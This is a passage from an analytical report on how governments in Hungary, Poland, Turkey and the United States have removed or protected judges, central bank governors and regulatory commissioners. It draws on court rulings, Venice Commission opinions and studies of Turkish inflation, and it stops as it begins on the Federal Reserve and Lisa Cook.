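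The government did not consult adequately on the amendment and justified it poorly. Fazekas and colleagues believe that Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him, but the government's explanatory memorandum offered little beyond a reference to "extraordinary authorisation by the voters". Because the memorandum did not detail what he had failed to do, it set no limit on the precedent, and any later two-thirds majority can claim the same authorisation.

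The age limit is easier to defend as a general rule than as a way to undo capture. According to the official reasons quoted by ma.hu, it had applied for 24 years until Fidesz abolished it in 2013 so that several judges elected by one party could complete their 12-year terms. The 2026 limit also removed only four judges, far fewer than the retirement rule of 2011. But a judge's age has nothing to do with how the judge was chosen, so the limit removes a fairly chosen judge of 70 and leaves a party's ally of 55 in place.

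Fazekas and colleagues proposed ending the terms of all judges whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful participation by the opposition. This would have removed more judges, but for the reason that made the Court's independence doubtful. They also wanted new rules to give the opposition a real part in choosing judges, with safeguards to stop it from blocking every candidate. Parliament did not adopt such rules. Tisza elected all six new judges with Fidesz absent, and the far-right Mi Hazánk voted against at least the five chosen in September. A future majority could therefore object that these judges, too, were elected without meaningful participation by the opposition, though Tisza could reply that Fidesz chose to stay away.

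Other appointments did become more independent. The judiciary now recommends up to three candidates each for president of the Kúria and president of the office that runs the courts, and Hungary's president must nominate one of them to parliament for each post. Restoring the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws also limits the government that proposed the change. This is the clearest difference from Fidesz, which removed that power after losing a case.

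The limits on political careers look much more like capture, since they don't repair any captured institution. The June amendment barred anyone from serving more than eight years as prime minister, counting past terms, which excludes Orbán. The 12-year limit on MPs, which according to OSW has no precedent in Europe, will stop many current Fidesz members from standing at the next election. It affects Tisza far less because Tisza is a new party.

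The Venice Commission had not yet given its opinion in late November 2026. According to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026), it planned to consider questions from both Sulyok and the government on 11 and 12 December. Its opinion will not bind Hungary, and parliament acted without waiting for it, as Fidesz did with the Fourth Amendment in 2013.

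The removed judges may also sue. Polt argued in a study published in June that they could turn to the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, according to Origo's *Átalakul az Alkotmánybíróság, pár napon belül négy alkotmánybírónak is távoznia kell* (2026). EU judges have already held, in the case over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, that a constitutional court's membership is not purely a domestic matter, so a judgment against PiS could help a judge appointed by Fidesz.

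### Poland without a constitutional majority

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with a majority in the Sejm, but it lacked the votes to amend the constitution and the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. Andrzej Duda, who had refused to swear in the judges elected in October 2015, was president until August 2025. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had the backing of PiS. A Polish president can send a bill to the Constitutional Tribunal before signing it, so the disputed judges could review a law meant to reform their own court.

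The coalition could still act without new laws. For example, it refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments, copying what PiS did in 2016. This does nothing to repair the court's membership, and a later government could do the same to a properly constituted Tribunal.

The Sejm can repair Poland's Constitutional Tribunal by waiting for judges' terms to end and electing their successors by an ordinary majority. The terms that began in December 2015 ended in December 2024. The president then has one remaining chance to obstruct the new judges, because they normally take their oath before him.

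In 2026 the Venice Commission issued an opinion on these oaths, described in TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*. The Commission considers the president's role ceremonial, so he should accept the oath promptly and has no right to check how the Sejm elected the judge. It adds that if he delays or refuses, Poland should let the judge swear the oath without him, provided that someone verifies the oath and the judge addresses and delivers it to him. The Tribunal took much the same view of the president's role in December 2015.

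The opinion gives the coalition a way to complete appointments without a new constitution, but it is only advice. A president who rejects it can keep treating the judges as unlawfully seated, and parties that lose before them can use this to dispute their rulings. The Commission also recommended that candidates for other courts be able to seek judicial review of a president's refusal to appoint them. In late 2026 the coalition still lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto and write either recommendation into law.

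Poland's low threshold for electing judges made the Tribunal easy to capture, but it also allows an ordinary majority to replace the judges installed during the capture as their terms end. But under Hungary's two-thirds rule, if Tisza had won only 60% of the seats in April 2026, it could not have removed Polt, and it would have needed votes from other parties to replace any judge whose term ran out.

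## Turkey: dismissed central bank governors and the inflation of 2021–2023

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, whereas the governing parties in Hungary and Poland had waited for the post to fall vacant before giving it to somebody sympathetic. Under the next governor, Turkey's central bank cut interest rates while prices were already rising fast. Annual inflation rose from about 19% in September 2021 to a peak of 85% a year later.

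### The legal change of 2018

Turkey made its central bank legally independent after a financial crisis in 2001, as part of IMF-led reforms. The central bank law gave the governor a five-year term, which the government could end early only on narrow grounds, such as breaking the ban on outside work. In 2017 a constitutional reform replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. Decree-Law no. 703 of 2018, which was meant to bring existing laws into line with the new system, also authorised the president to appoint and dismiss the governor and deputy governors, as Business Recorder reports. The president no longer had to show misconduct to dismiss them. A later decree dropped the requirement that deputy governors have ten years' professional experience, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Turkey Revokes Experience Requirement for Central Bank Deputy Governor*.

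The central bank had lost much of its actual independence before 2018. RANE's *Turkey a case study in economic policymaking under increased political centralization* (2024) notes that until the mid-2010s, other senior figures in Erdoğan's party, the AKP, still had some influence over economic policy, and many of them favored conventional policies. As they lost influence, the bank lost its protection inside the government. *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2022) describes how the bank had been avoiding open conflict with the government since about 2010. It left its official rate low, which pleased the government, but made commercial banks borrow through more expensive channels, including an emergency lending window not previously used for this purpose. This raised the actual cost of borrowing somewhat, but not enough to contain inflation.

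### The governors from Çetinkaya to Karahan

| Governor | Left office | Policy rate on leaving | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | 6 July 2019 | 24% | Erdoğan said he had not cut rates when told to |
| Murat Uysal | 7 November 2020 | 10.25% | None stated; the lira was at a record low |
| Naci Ağbal | 20 March 2021 | 19% | None stated; he had just raised rates |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 9 June 2023 | 8.5% | Replaced when economic policy changed after the elections |
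| Hafize Gaye Erkan | 2 February 2024 | 45% | Resigned, blaming "smears" against her |
| Fatih Karahan | In office since 3 February 2024 | | |

Business Recorder counts all five departures as dismissals, although Erkan said she had resigned. Either way, the bank changed governors about 1.1 times a year between July 2019 and February 2024, more than four times the rate Cukierman and colleagues treat as a sign of low independence.

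Erdoğan explained the first dismissal openly. Carnegie Endowment (2019) quotes him as saying that the government had told Çetinkaya several times to cut rates and that "He didn't do what was necessary." Çetinkaya's successors therefore knew they could be dismissed for not cutting rates. Uysal cut the rate by more than half, and during the pandemic the bank spent heavily from its foreign currency reserves to support the lira. Erdoğan dismissed him too once the policy had produced a currency crisis, so obedience did not guarantee that a governor would keep the job.

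Ağbal, the next governor, raised the policy rate from 10.25% to 19% in less than five months. The last rise, of two percentage points, came on Thursday 18 March 2021. Inflation was 15.6% on the latest figures, so lenders could again earn a return above inflation. According to GlobalCapital's *Turkey*, investors welcomed the rise and had begun to believe that Turkey was returning to conventional policy. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal on Saturday 20 March. When markets reopened, the lira fell sharply and lost the gains of the preceding weeks.

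The replacement, Kavcıoğlu, was a former AKP member of parliament who had recently written newspaper columns arguing that high interest rates cause inflation. He did not cut rates for six months, but the lira fell well before then because investors expected him to cut them. From then on, governors who raised rates also had to persuade investors that they would remain in office long enough to keep rates high.

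### Erdoğan's claim about interest rates

Most economists think that higher interest rates reduce inflation. Borrowing becomes more expensive and saving more rewarding, so people spend less and firms have less room to raise prices. Higher rates also attract money into the currency, which makes imports cheaper. Erdoğan argued the reverse, saying in August 2021 that "high interest rates would bring us higher inflation" and predicting that inflation would stop accelerating because Turkey was moving to lower rates.

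Erdoğan's supporters could point out that countries with high inflation usually have high interest rates, because lenders want compensation for the value their money will lose. Over the long run, the interest rate equals the real return on lending plus expected inflation, and monetary policy has little effect on the real return. If a country keeps its interest rate permanently lower, then, inflation must eventually be lower too. Economists call a policy based on this reasoning neo-Fisherian, after Irving Fisher, and one of Erdoğan's advisers cited the academic work on it in a 2018 newspaper column.

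Gürkaynak and colleagues explain when this reasoning works and why it failed in Turkey. They describe a central bank's behaviour with a simple rule, known as a Taylor rule:

policy rate = normal real rate + inflation target + φ × (inflation − inflation target)

φ measures how strongly the bank reacts when inflation is off target. Suppose the normal real rate is 2%, the target is 5% and inflation is 20%. If φ is 1.5, the bank sets its rate at 29.5%, well above inflation, so borrowing is expensive in real terms. If φ is 0.5, it sets the rate at 14.5%, and borrowers repay less in real value than they received. The bank has to keep φ above 1, because below that each rise in inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and adds to spending.

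When a central bank keeps its rate low despite high inflation, the public can explain this in two ways. It may believe that the bank has adopted a lower inflation target and will achieve it. Firms then raise prices by less, and inflation falls, as the neo-Fisherians predict. Or it may conclude that the bank no longer reacts much to inflation, in which case firms expect higher prices and raise their own. The outcome depends on whether people trust the bank, and a president who dismisses governors for raising rates gives them good reason to believe the second explanation.

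Gürkaynak and colleagues also estimated φ from Turkish data, letting it vary over time. Their estimate was consistent with a φ of at least 1 in the years after 2002, fell below 1 around 2010, and was soon statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interest rates had therefore largely stopped responding to inflation about eight years before the law let the president dismiss the governor. In autumn 2021 φ was in effect negative, because the bank cut its rate as inflation rose.

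### The rate cuts and the protected deposits

In August 2021, with inflation at 18.95%, the central bank's rate-setting committee resisted President Erdoğan's call for a cut and promised to keep the policy rate above inflation until inflation had clearly fallen. The lira rose by about 4% over the following weeks. In September the committee broke its promise and cut the rate by one percentage point. It cut by two more points in October, a week after Erdoğan replaced two deputy governors, and by one point in both November and December, which brought the rate to 14%.

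Between the day before the first cut and 20 December, the price of a dollar in lira more than doubled. Official inflation reached 36% by the end of the year. Under what it called the Turkish Economic Model, the government had expected low rates to make exports competitive, which would close the gap between what Turkey earned and spent abroad, stabilise the lira and so reduce inflation (Kara and Simsek 2025, *Türkiye's Homemade Crises*). But low rates also encouraged spending at home, including on imports, and the gap widened.

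The policy rate directly affects only very short-term loans between banks. As the central bank cut it, the yield on five-year government bonds and the rates on consumer loans rose, because lenders expected more inflation.

Monetary policy was extremely loose by August 2022. At the start of that month the policy rate was still 14% and annual inflation was about 80%. The real interest rate, the policy rate minus inflation, was therefore about −66%, though subtraction exaggerates the loss to savers when inflation is this high. At 14% interest, 100 lira in the bank would grow to 114 lira in a year. If prices rose by 80% over that year, goods that had cost 100 lira would cost 180, and the savings would buy 114 ÷ 180, or 63%, of what they had bought before. The saver would lose 37% of the money's value, and anyone who could borrow at 14% would gain it.

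Savers had an obvious reason to move their money into dollars, and on 20 December 2021 the government announced a scheme to stop them. Protected deposits, known by the Turkish initials KKM, paid the interest on a lira deposit or the rise in the price of the dollar, whichever was higher. If a deposit of 1,000 lira earned 14% and the dollar rose by 40%, the saver received 1,400 lira instead of 1,140, and the state paid the difference of 260. The announcement, large sales of the central bank's foreign reserves, and pressure on big depositors together halted the lira's fall. At the end of the year a dollar still cost about 60% more than in early September.

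Kara and Simsek compare the scheme to an interest rate rise that applied only to savers. Borrowers kept their cheap loans, and taxpayers or the central bank covered the difference. The scheme was also dangerous because the state owed more whenever the lira fell. If enough depositors feared that the state could not pay, they would buy dollars, which would weaken the lira, increase what the state owed and further justify their fear.

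bne IntelliNews' *Turkey's FX-protected deposits scheme leaves behind $60bn price tag* puts the final cost at $60 billion. Yorukoglu, in *Discussion on "Turkiye's Homemade Crisis"*, defends the scheme more than Kara and Simsek do. He credits it with preventing a run on the currency and argues that policymakers deliberately avoided a significant cost to the budget by putting most of the burden on the lira and the banks. He may be right that it prevented a run, but the run was a danger mainly because the bank had cut rates with inflation at 19%. And costs that fall on a central bank or a currency still fall on the public, without parliament voting on them.

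### How much of the inflation came from policy

Many countries had high inflation in 2022, when energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Acı düşüşün uzun güzü* (2022) points out that Turkey was especially exposed because it imports much of its energy and many of the materials its factories use. But inflation in the euro area, also a large energy importer, peaked below 11%. Turkey's imports also cost more because the lira had collapsed, so the rate cuts caused part of what looks like an energy shock.

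Two studies use the synthetic control method to estimate how Turkey's monetary policy affected inflation. Researchers estimate what would have happened without a policy change by using a weighted mix of other countries whose inflation closely followed Turkey's before the change. Çifter, Erhan and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of unorthodox monetary policy on inflation in Türkiye*, applied the method to the period after mid-2018 and found that inflation could have stayed at around 20% under conventional policy instead of peaking at 85%. Tetik and Ciğeroğlu, in *Unconventional Monetary Policies in Emerging Markets*, started from the interest rate cuts of 2021 and also attributed most of the surge to policy. As a check, they repeated the calculation as if other countries had made the change, and Turkey's result still stood out.

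The method accounts well for global inflation, because higher energy prices affected the comparison countries too. It accounts less well for factors that affected only Turkey or affected it more than the other countries, such as its heavy dependence on imported energy. The estimate of 20% is therefore less certain than the conclusion that policy caused most of the difference. The estimate is also four times the bank's 5% target, so Turkey would still have had a serious inflation problem under conventional policy after 2018.

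Gürkaynak and colleagues study the longer period before the 2021 interest rate cuts, so the energy shock of 2022 cannot explain their findings. By September 2021, a dollar cost more than five times as many lira as in early 2003, while its average price in other emerging market currencies had risen by only about 30%. Most of the divergence came after 2011. They also tested two rival explanations. Turkey's public debt fell from about 40% of GDP in 2010 to 28% in 2017, whereas governments that push a central bank to keep rates low sometimes do so because they cannot afford the interest on their debt. After 2010, unexpected changes in US interest rates did not explain the extra return that investors demanded on Turkish bonds.

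Their evidence on institutions is weaker. International ratings of Turkey's rule of law fell as inflation and depreciation rose, but there is only one rating a year, and any two things that steadily worsen over 18 years will be correlated.

These studies measure the effect of low interest rates, not the loss of independence directly, and an independent bank can also make mistakes. Kavcıoğlu apparently believed what he had written about interest rates, so he may not have needed much pressure to cut them. But he held the post because Erdoğan had removed a governor who disagreed. The committee had also stated the conventional policy correctly in its promise of August 2021, a month before the bank abandoned it. Both facts make the cuts hard to explain without the president's influence.

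### Why the policy lasted until 2023

While prices soared, Turkey's output rose by 5.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2023, the fastest growth among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to its *Staying the course on macroeconomic stabilisation*. Firms and households that could get cheap loans did well. Inflation reduced the real value of wages, but workers had no single decision to blame, and protected deposits partly sheltered some savers. Gürkaynak and colleagues think Turkey's frequent elections and referendums had long made the government want faster growth than the economy could sustain. Erdoğan won the presidential election of May 2023 despite the inflation.

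Investors reacted badly to Ağbal's dismissal, but not to every removal of a senior central bank official. *Central Bank Independence and stock market outcomes* (2023) examined Istanbul share prices around five decrees removing such officials between 2018 and 2021. Shares did better than expected after the first two decrees and worse than expected after the other three. Some investors may have liked the prospect of cheaper loans at first. By the time markets were consistently hostile, the president had already removed the officials most likely to resist him. The government also used its reserves, the protected deposits and tighter controls on banks to delay the consequences.

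These measures had limits. By mid-2023 Turkey still spent far more abroad than it earned, needed growing amounts of foreign currency and faced potentially large payments on protected deposits. Kara and Simsek argue that fear of a combined currency and debt crisis forced the return to conventional policy. The government could not avoid such a crisis by printing lira, because that would have weakened the currency and increased what it owed depositors. With the election over, Erdoğan also had less to lose from slower growth. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek as finance minister and Erkan as central bank governor. The bank raised its rate from 8.5% in June 2023 to 45% by January 2024, and later to 50% under Karahan.

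The reversal required no new legal protection for the bank, because Erdoğan wanted the higher rates. A law limiting his power to dismiss governors would have made the new policy more believable, but he would have lost the option of changing his mind. Without one, the bank had to earn trust by keeping rates high for a long time. In mid-2025 its policy rate was still above 45% with inflation at around 35%, and Kara and Simsek judged that the public still did not expect inflation to return to target. Yorukoglu is more optimistic, because expectations had begun to respond to the policy rate again. Çalışkan, Dokumacı and colleagues, who work at the bank, describe how it wound down the protected deposits during 2025.

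### The Constitutional Court's ruling

On 4 June 2024 the Constitutional Court published a ruling that annulled parts of Decree-Law no. 703, including the president's power to dismiss the governor before the end of a term. The main opposition party had brought the case in 2018, but the ruling came after all the departures in the table. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) gives mostly formal reasons. Parliament had authorised the decree for limited purposes, and many of its provisions went beyond them or covered subjects that only a statute may regulate. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court rules to annul key parts of last year's decree law*, the court gave parliament a year to pass new rules.

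The ruling protected parliament's right to decide who could dismiss a governor, but Erdoğan's alliance had a majority there. His adviser Mehmet Uçum claimed that the president still had the power to dismiss governors under a separate presidential decree on senior appointments. The justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, made a similar argument based on Article 104 of the constitution, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*.

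The Turkish parliament (TBMM) then took up a series of bills to replace the annulled rules. The sponsors of one bill, which TBMM published, said they had re-enacted a large part of the decree word for word. It is unclear whether any of the bills covered the central bank governor. Erdoğan has not tested this by dismissing Karahan, who was still in office in December 2026.

Official inflation fell from 49.4% in September 2024 to 30.9% in December 2025, according to the IMF's *Republic of Türkiye 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Progress then slowed, partly because of the Iran war. The latest figure is 30.08% for November 2026, with a policy rate of 36%, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's inflation edges back above 30%, but underlying trend eases*. The real interest rate is now about 6%, compared with −66% in August 2022. However, ENAG, an independent group of Turkish economists, estimates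 inflation at 44.57%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ضغوط الغذاء والسكن تعقّد مسار خفض التضخم في تركيا* (2026). By that estimate, the real rate would still be negative. The central bank does not expect inflation below 10% until 2029.

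## The dismissal of US agency heads and the end of their legal protection

Turkey's president gained the legal power to dismiss a central bank governor in 2018 and first used it in 2019. In the United States, the dismissals came before the change in the law. President Donald Trump began dismissing members of independent commissions in early 2025, when federal statutes allowed this only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the Constitution does not permit such limits for most regulators.

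### The multi-member commission

Congress put many American regulators under a group of commissioners instead of a single head. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914 to prevent unfair competition, is typical. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses the chair, but the law allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A new president therefore had to work with some commissioners chosen by the previous one.

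The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies, without giving a cause listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but it held unanimously that FTC commissioners were different because they exercised no executive power. In its view, they acted "quasi-legislatively" when they filled in the details of a law and "quasi-judicially" when they decided cases, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss them.

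Within weeks of the ruling, the House built on it by adding for-cause protection to a bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. Dozens of agencies eventually had similar protection. A few others, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, had no such rule in their statutes, but presidents generally treated their members as protected.

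The Supreme Court later narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal without cause, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Commissions kept their protection, but the Court had by then said it no longer accepted the 1935 description of the FTC as an agency without executive power.

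### How the protection failed before the ruling

Trump dismissed dozens of commission members who had for-cause protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). His administration argued that the protection was unconstitutional, and mostly did not accuse the members of misconduct. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

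Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants, were among the first officials dismissed. Lower courts ordered the government to let them keep working because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court suspended those orders in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that the government was likely to show that both boards exercised considerable executive power, and that letting a dismissed officer use that power would do more harm than keeping a wrongfully dismissed officer from her duties. The Court also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements.

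This comparison weighed the government's interests against those of the dismissed officer. It left out the civil servants, workers and employers whose cases the boards decide. They also have an interest in having board members whom the president cannot dismiss for an unwelcome decision.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Before the dismissals, the FTC had two Republicans, two Democrats and a vacancy. Trump's nominee for the vacant seat was awaiting confirmation, so the president could have expected a Republican majority soon without dismissing anyone. The dismissals removed the Democrats, who could have published dissents and questioned the majority from inside the agency.

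Bedoya formally resigned during the lawsuit, and the trial court dismissed his claims as moot but ruled for Slaughter. On 2 September the appeals court refused to suspend her reinstatement, because the Supreme Court had already decided the same question about the same agency. Later that month the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement without explanation and agreed to hear the case. Its order kept Slaughter out of office for the nine months until the final ruling.

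For-cause protection had thus stopped working more than a year before the Court struck it down. Lower courts still enforced the statutes, but commissioners could see that winning there might not keep them in office. In Poland in 2018, by contrast, an interim order from the EU's Court of Justice required the government to reinstate Supreme Court judges while their case continued. Interim orders matter a great deal for officials with fixed terms because much of the term can pass before the lawsuit ends.

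### The majority's argument for presidential control

The Supreme Court decided the question in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the constitutional clause vesting "the executive Power" in a president. In 1787 most American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council. The Constitution's drafters chose a single president instead. Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's main defenders, argued that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame.

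One person cannot carry out every law, so the president needs officers to act for him. Roberts reasoned that a president can answer for what those officers do only if he can dismiss them. Voters can then punish the president for an officer's bad decision. A commissioner protected from dismissal breaks this connection because she can use the president's power against his wishes, and voters cannot remove her. This argument is a constitutional version of the complaint that insulated bodies are unaccountable.

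Roberts found support in a 1789 debate in the first Congress over who could dismiss the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. A draft bill said the president could. Congress replaced this with wording that assumed he already had the power, because an express grant might have implied that the power came from Congress. Roberts concluded that dismissal is part of the executive power and that a statute therefore cannot restrict it.

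The majority then had to decide whether the FTC exercises executive power. Its test is whether an agency "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, and the Court pointed to three of its powers:

- It issues binding rules, for example on unfair business practices and websites' collection of children's data.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own proceedings.
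- It sues in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

An agency with powers like these must answer to the president, regardless of how many members it has or which parties they belong to. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, keeping only the principle that an agency with no executive power need not be under presidential control. Congress might still be able to protect a body that only investigates and reports to Congress. Under this test, an American regulator generally cannot have both power over private companies and protection from the president. The same limit would apply to an AI value authority created by federal statute if it could order companies to change how their systems answer.

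Slaughter had accepted that the president must be able to dismiss purely executive officers, but asked the Court to let Congress make reasonable exceptions. Roberts replied that this would not really limit Congress, which could then protect the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. He also rejected the argument that Congress had relied on the old rule for 90 years, since in his view one branch of government cannot acquire another's power through long use. He added that agencies independent of the president often become more obedient to Congress.

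The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address lower-ranking officers. Protection for those officers may matter less than it seems, because a president can order an agency's head to dismiss a subordinate and can dismiss the head for refusing, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception and let one of its governors, Lisa Cook, stay in office for the time being, as Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

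### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the removal of officials to Congress and the president. It explicitly provides only for impeachment, by Congress, and it lets Congress create the offices that a president fills. In her view, Roberts had assumed that executive power includes an unlimited power of dismissal. The English Crown had no such power, since Parliament often restricted the removal of royal officers. Even Hamilton, who argued for a single president, wrote that the Senate would have to consent to dismissals.

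Sotomayor also read the debate of 1789 differently. The main dispute was whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to dismiss an officer, and no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. Roberts answered that these are the same question, because Congress cannot restrict a power that the Constitution gives the president. James Madison, who led the winning side, did say that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the power, but not everyone who voted with him necessarily agreed. Sotomayor cites Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work Roberts also uses, who concluded that the decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify the president's power. The debate is therefore much better evidence against a Senate veto than against for-cause protection.

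The dissent relies heavily on what governments did later. In 1887, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members were protected from dismissal. More than a dozen presidents then accepted similar agencies, which Congress designed on the assumption that the protection was valid. Roberts replied that a common practice can still be unconstitutional. In 1983, for example, the Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let a single chamber of Congress override executive decisions. Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions over 50 years. Sotomayor argued that this case was different because the Constitution explicitly states how Congress must pass laws but has no comparable rule about dismissing commissioners.

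She agreed that accountability to the president has value, but argued that continuity and impartiality do too. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. For-cause protection also supported the FTC's party-balance rule and seven-year terms, because without it a president can dismiss the opposition party's members and end any commissioner's term at any time. By the time of the ruling, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

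Each side is most convincing when it criticizes the other's rule. In 1935 the Court could protect the FTC only by saying that an agency that prosecuted companies had no executive power, and Sotomayor defends the result of that case more than this claim. But Roberts's rule makes an exception for the Federal Reserve that its logic does not explain. If voters lose control whenever a president cannot dismiss an official, they lose control of the Federal Reserve too. The majority defends the exception on historical grounds, since early national banks were also independent. As Sotomayor observes, that does not explain why political interference is a constitutional concern for interest rates but not for nuclear safety.

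### Powers that Congress granted on condition of independence

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned about the ruling's effects in a separate opinion. Before 1935, any power that Congress gave to an agency also increased the president's power. After *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress could let commissions write rules and decide cases without giving the president full control over them. Congress then gave the commissions broad powers, often with little guidance. The new ruling leaves those powers in place and puts the president in charge of them.

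Gorsuch was especially concerned about a president using several agencies together. A company that had fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and then have the FTC ban one of its business practices and another agency bring a case against it. He also mentioned that in September 2025 the FCC's chairman had objected to a late-night host's remarks and threatened broadcasters, saying there would be "additional work" for the FCC if they did not act.

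It is uncertain whether Congress would have granted these agencies so much power without protecting their heads from dismissal. Gorsuch noted that Congress also gave broad powers to ordinary departments, whose heads presidents could always dismiss. The evidence that the protection mattered to Congress is stronger for the FTC. Both Gorsuch and Sotomayor cite a 1941 study by Robert Cushman, which found that nobody had proposed creating the commission without making it independent.

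If the FTC's powers did depend on its independence, the Court could have restored the bargain by striking down any powers that went too far and keeping the commissioners' protection, as Sotomayor suggested. The majority instead removed the protection and left the rest of the law alone, which is the Court's usual practice in these cases.

Congress cannot easily take the powers back. It granted them by simple majorities, but a president will probably veto a bill that reduces his own authority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, and he wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking and judging Congress may delegate. Those limits would reduce the president's new powers but would not make the regulators independent again.

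### What Congress can still do

Congress cannot restore for-cause protection at the FTC by passing the same law again, because the Court based its ruling on the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service identifies several other options, but each has an obvious weakness.

| Option | How it could limit the president | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold confirmation | The Senate rejects nominees or refuses to vote on them | Seats stay empty, and the agency may be unable to act |
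| Take back powers | Congress narrows an agency's powers, divides them among other agencies or abolishes the agency | The president can veto the bill |
| Require a quorum | The agency cannot act with too few members | A president who wants it inactive can dismiss members |
| Require a supermajority | Decisions need at least one vote from the minority party | The president can dismiss the minority's members |
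| Add procedural rules | The agency must complete set procedures before it acts | Procedures slow decisions but do not change who directs the agency |

The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and he cannot veto that refusal because it does not require a new law. But this requires a majority of senators willing to oppose him, and it does not affect members already in office.

The effect of a supermajority rule would depend on its wording. Suppose a commission has five seats, three held by the president's party, and the law requires four votes for any decision. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the commission can no longer decide anything. If the law instead requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can still make decisions. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether limits on how many members may come from one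 party are still enforceable. Without those limits, a president could try to fill every seat with members of his own party.

These options all restrain what an agency does, but unlike for-cause protection, none would let a commissioner safely start a case against a company the president wanted to protect. They are more useful against a president who wants to use an agency aggressively than against one who wants it to do nothing.

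### Other commissions after the ruling

The ruling directly concerned the FTC, but it weakened the position of commissioners at dozens of other agencies. The National Law Review names the FCC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Their members can probably no longer rely on for-cause protection, because these agencies, like the FTC, regulate private companies.

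Days after the ruling, the Trump administration dismissed Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that Christy McCormick, the only remaining Republican, resigned. The fourth commissioner had left in April, so the bipartisan commission had no members about four months before the midterm elections. A White House official cited *Slaughter* as authority for the president to remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections.

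The Court's test may not cover this commission. According to Scripps News, the commission's stated mission is to help officials improve how they run elections and to help Americans vote. That looks more like giving advice than enforcing a law against private parties, and the majority declined to say where executive power ends. The White House nevertheless treated the decision as permission to dismiss the commissioners without waiting for a court to settle that question.

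## Pressure on the US Federal Reserve and the case of Lisa Cook

The Supreme Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. On the same day, it let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Cook was still voting on interest rates in autumn 2026, and Trump was still trying to dismiss her.

### The Fed's protections

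A board of seven governors supervises the Fed. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills only two of the seven seats in a four-year term. The president may dismiss a governor only "for cause", a term the law does not define. The board also sets its own budget without congressional approval and funds it from the Fed's income, which is mostly interest on its securities.

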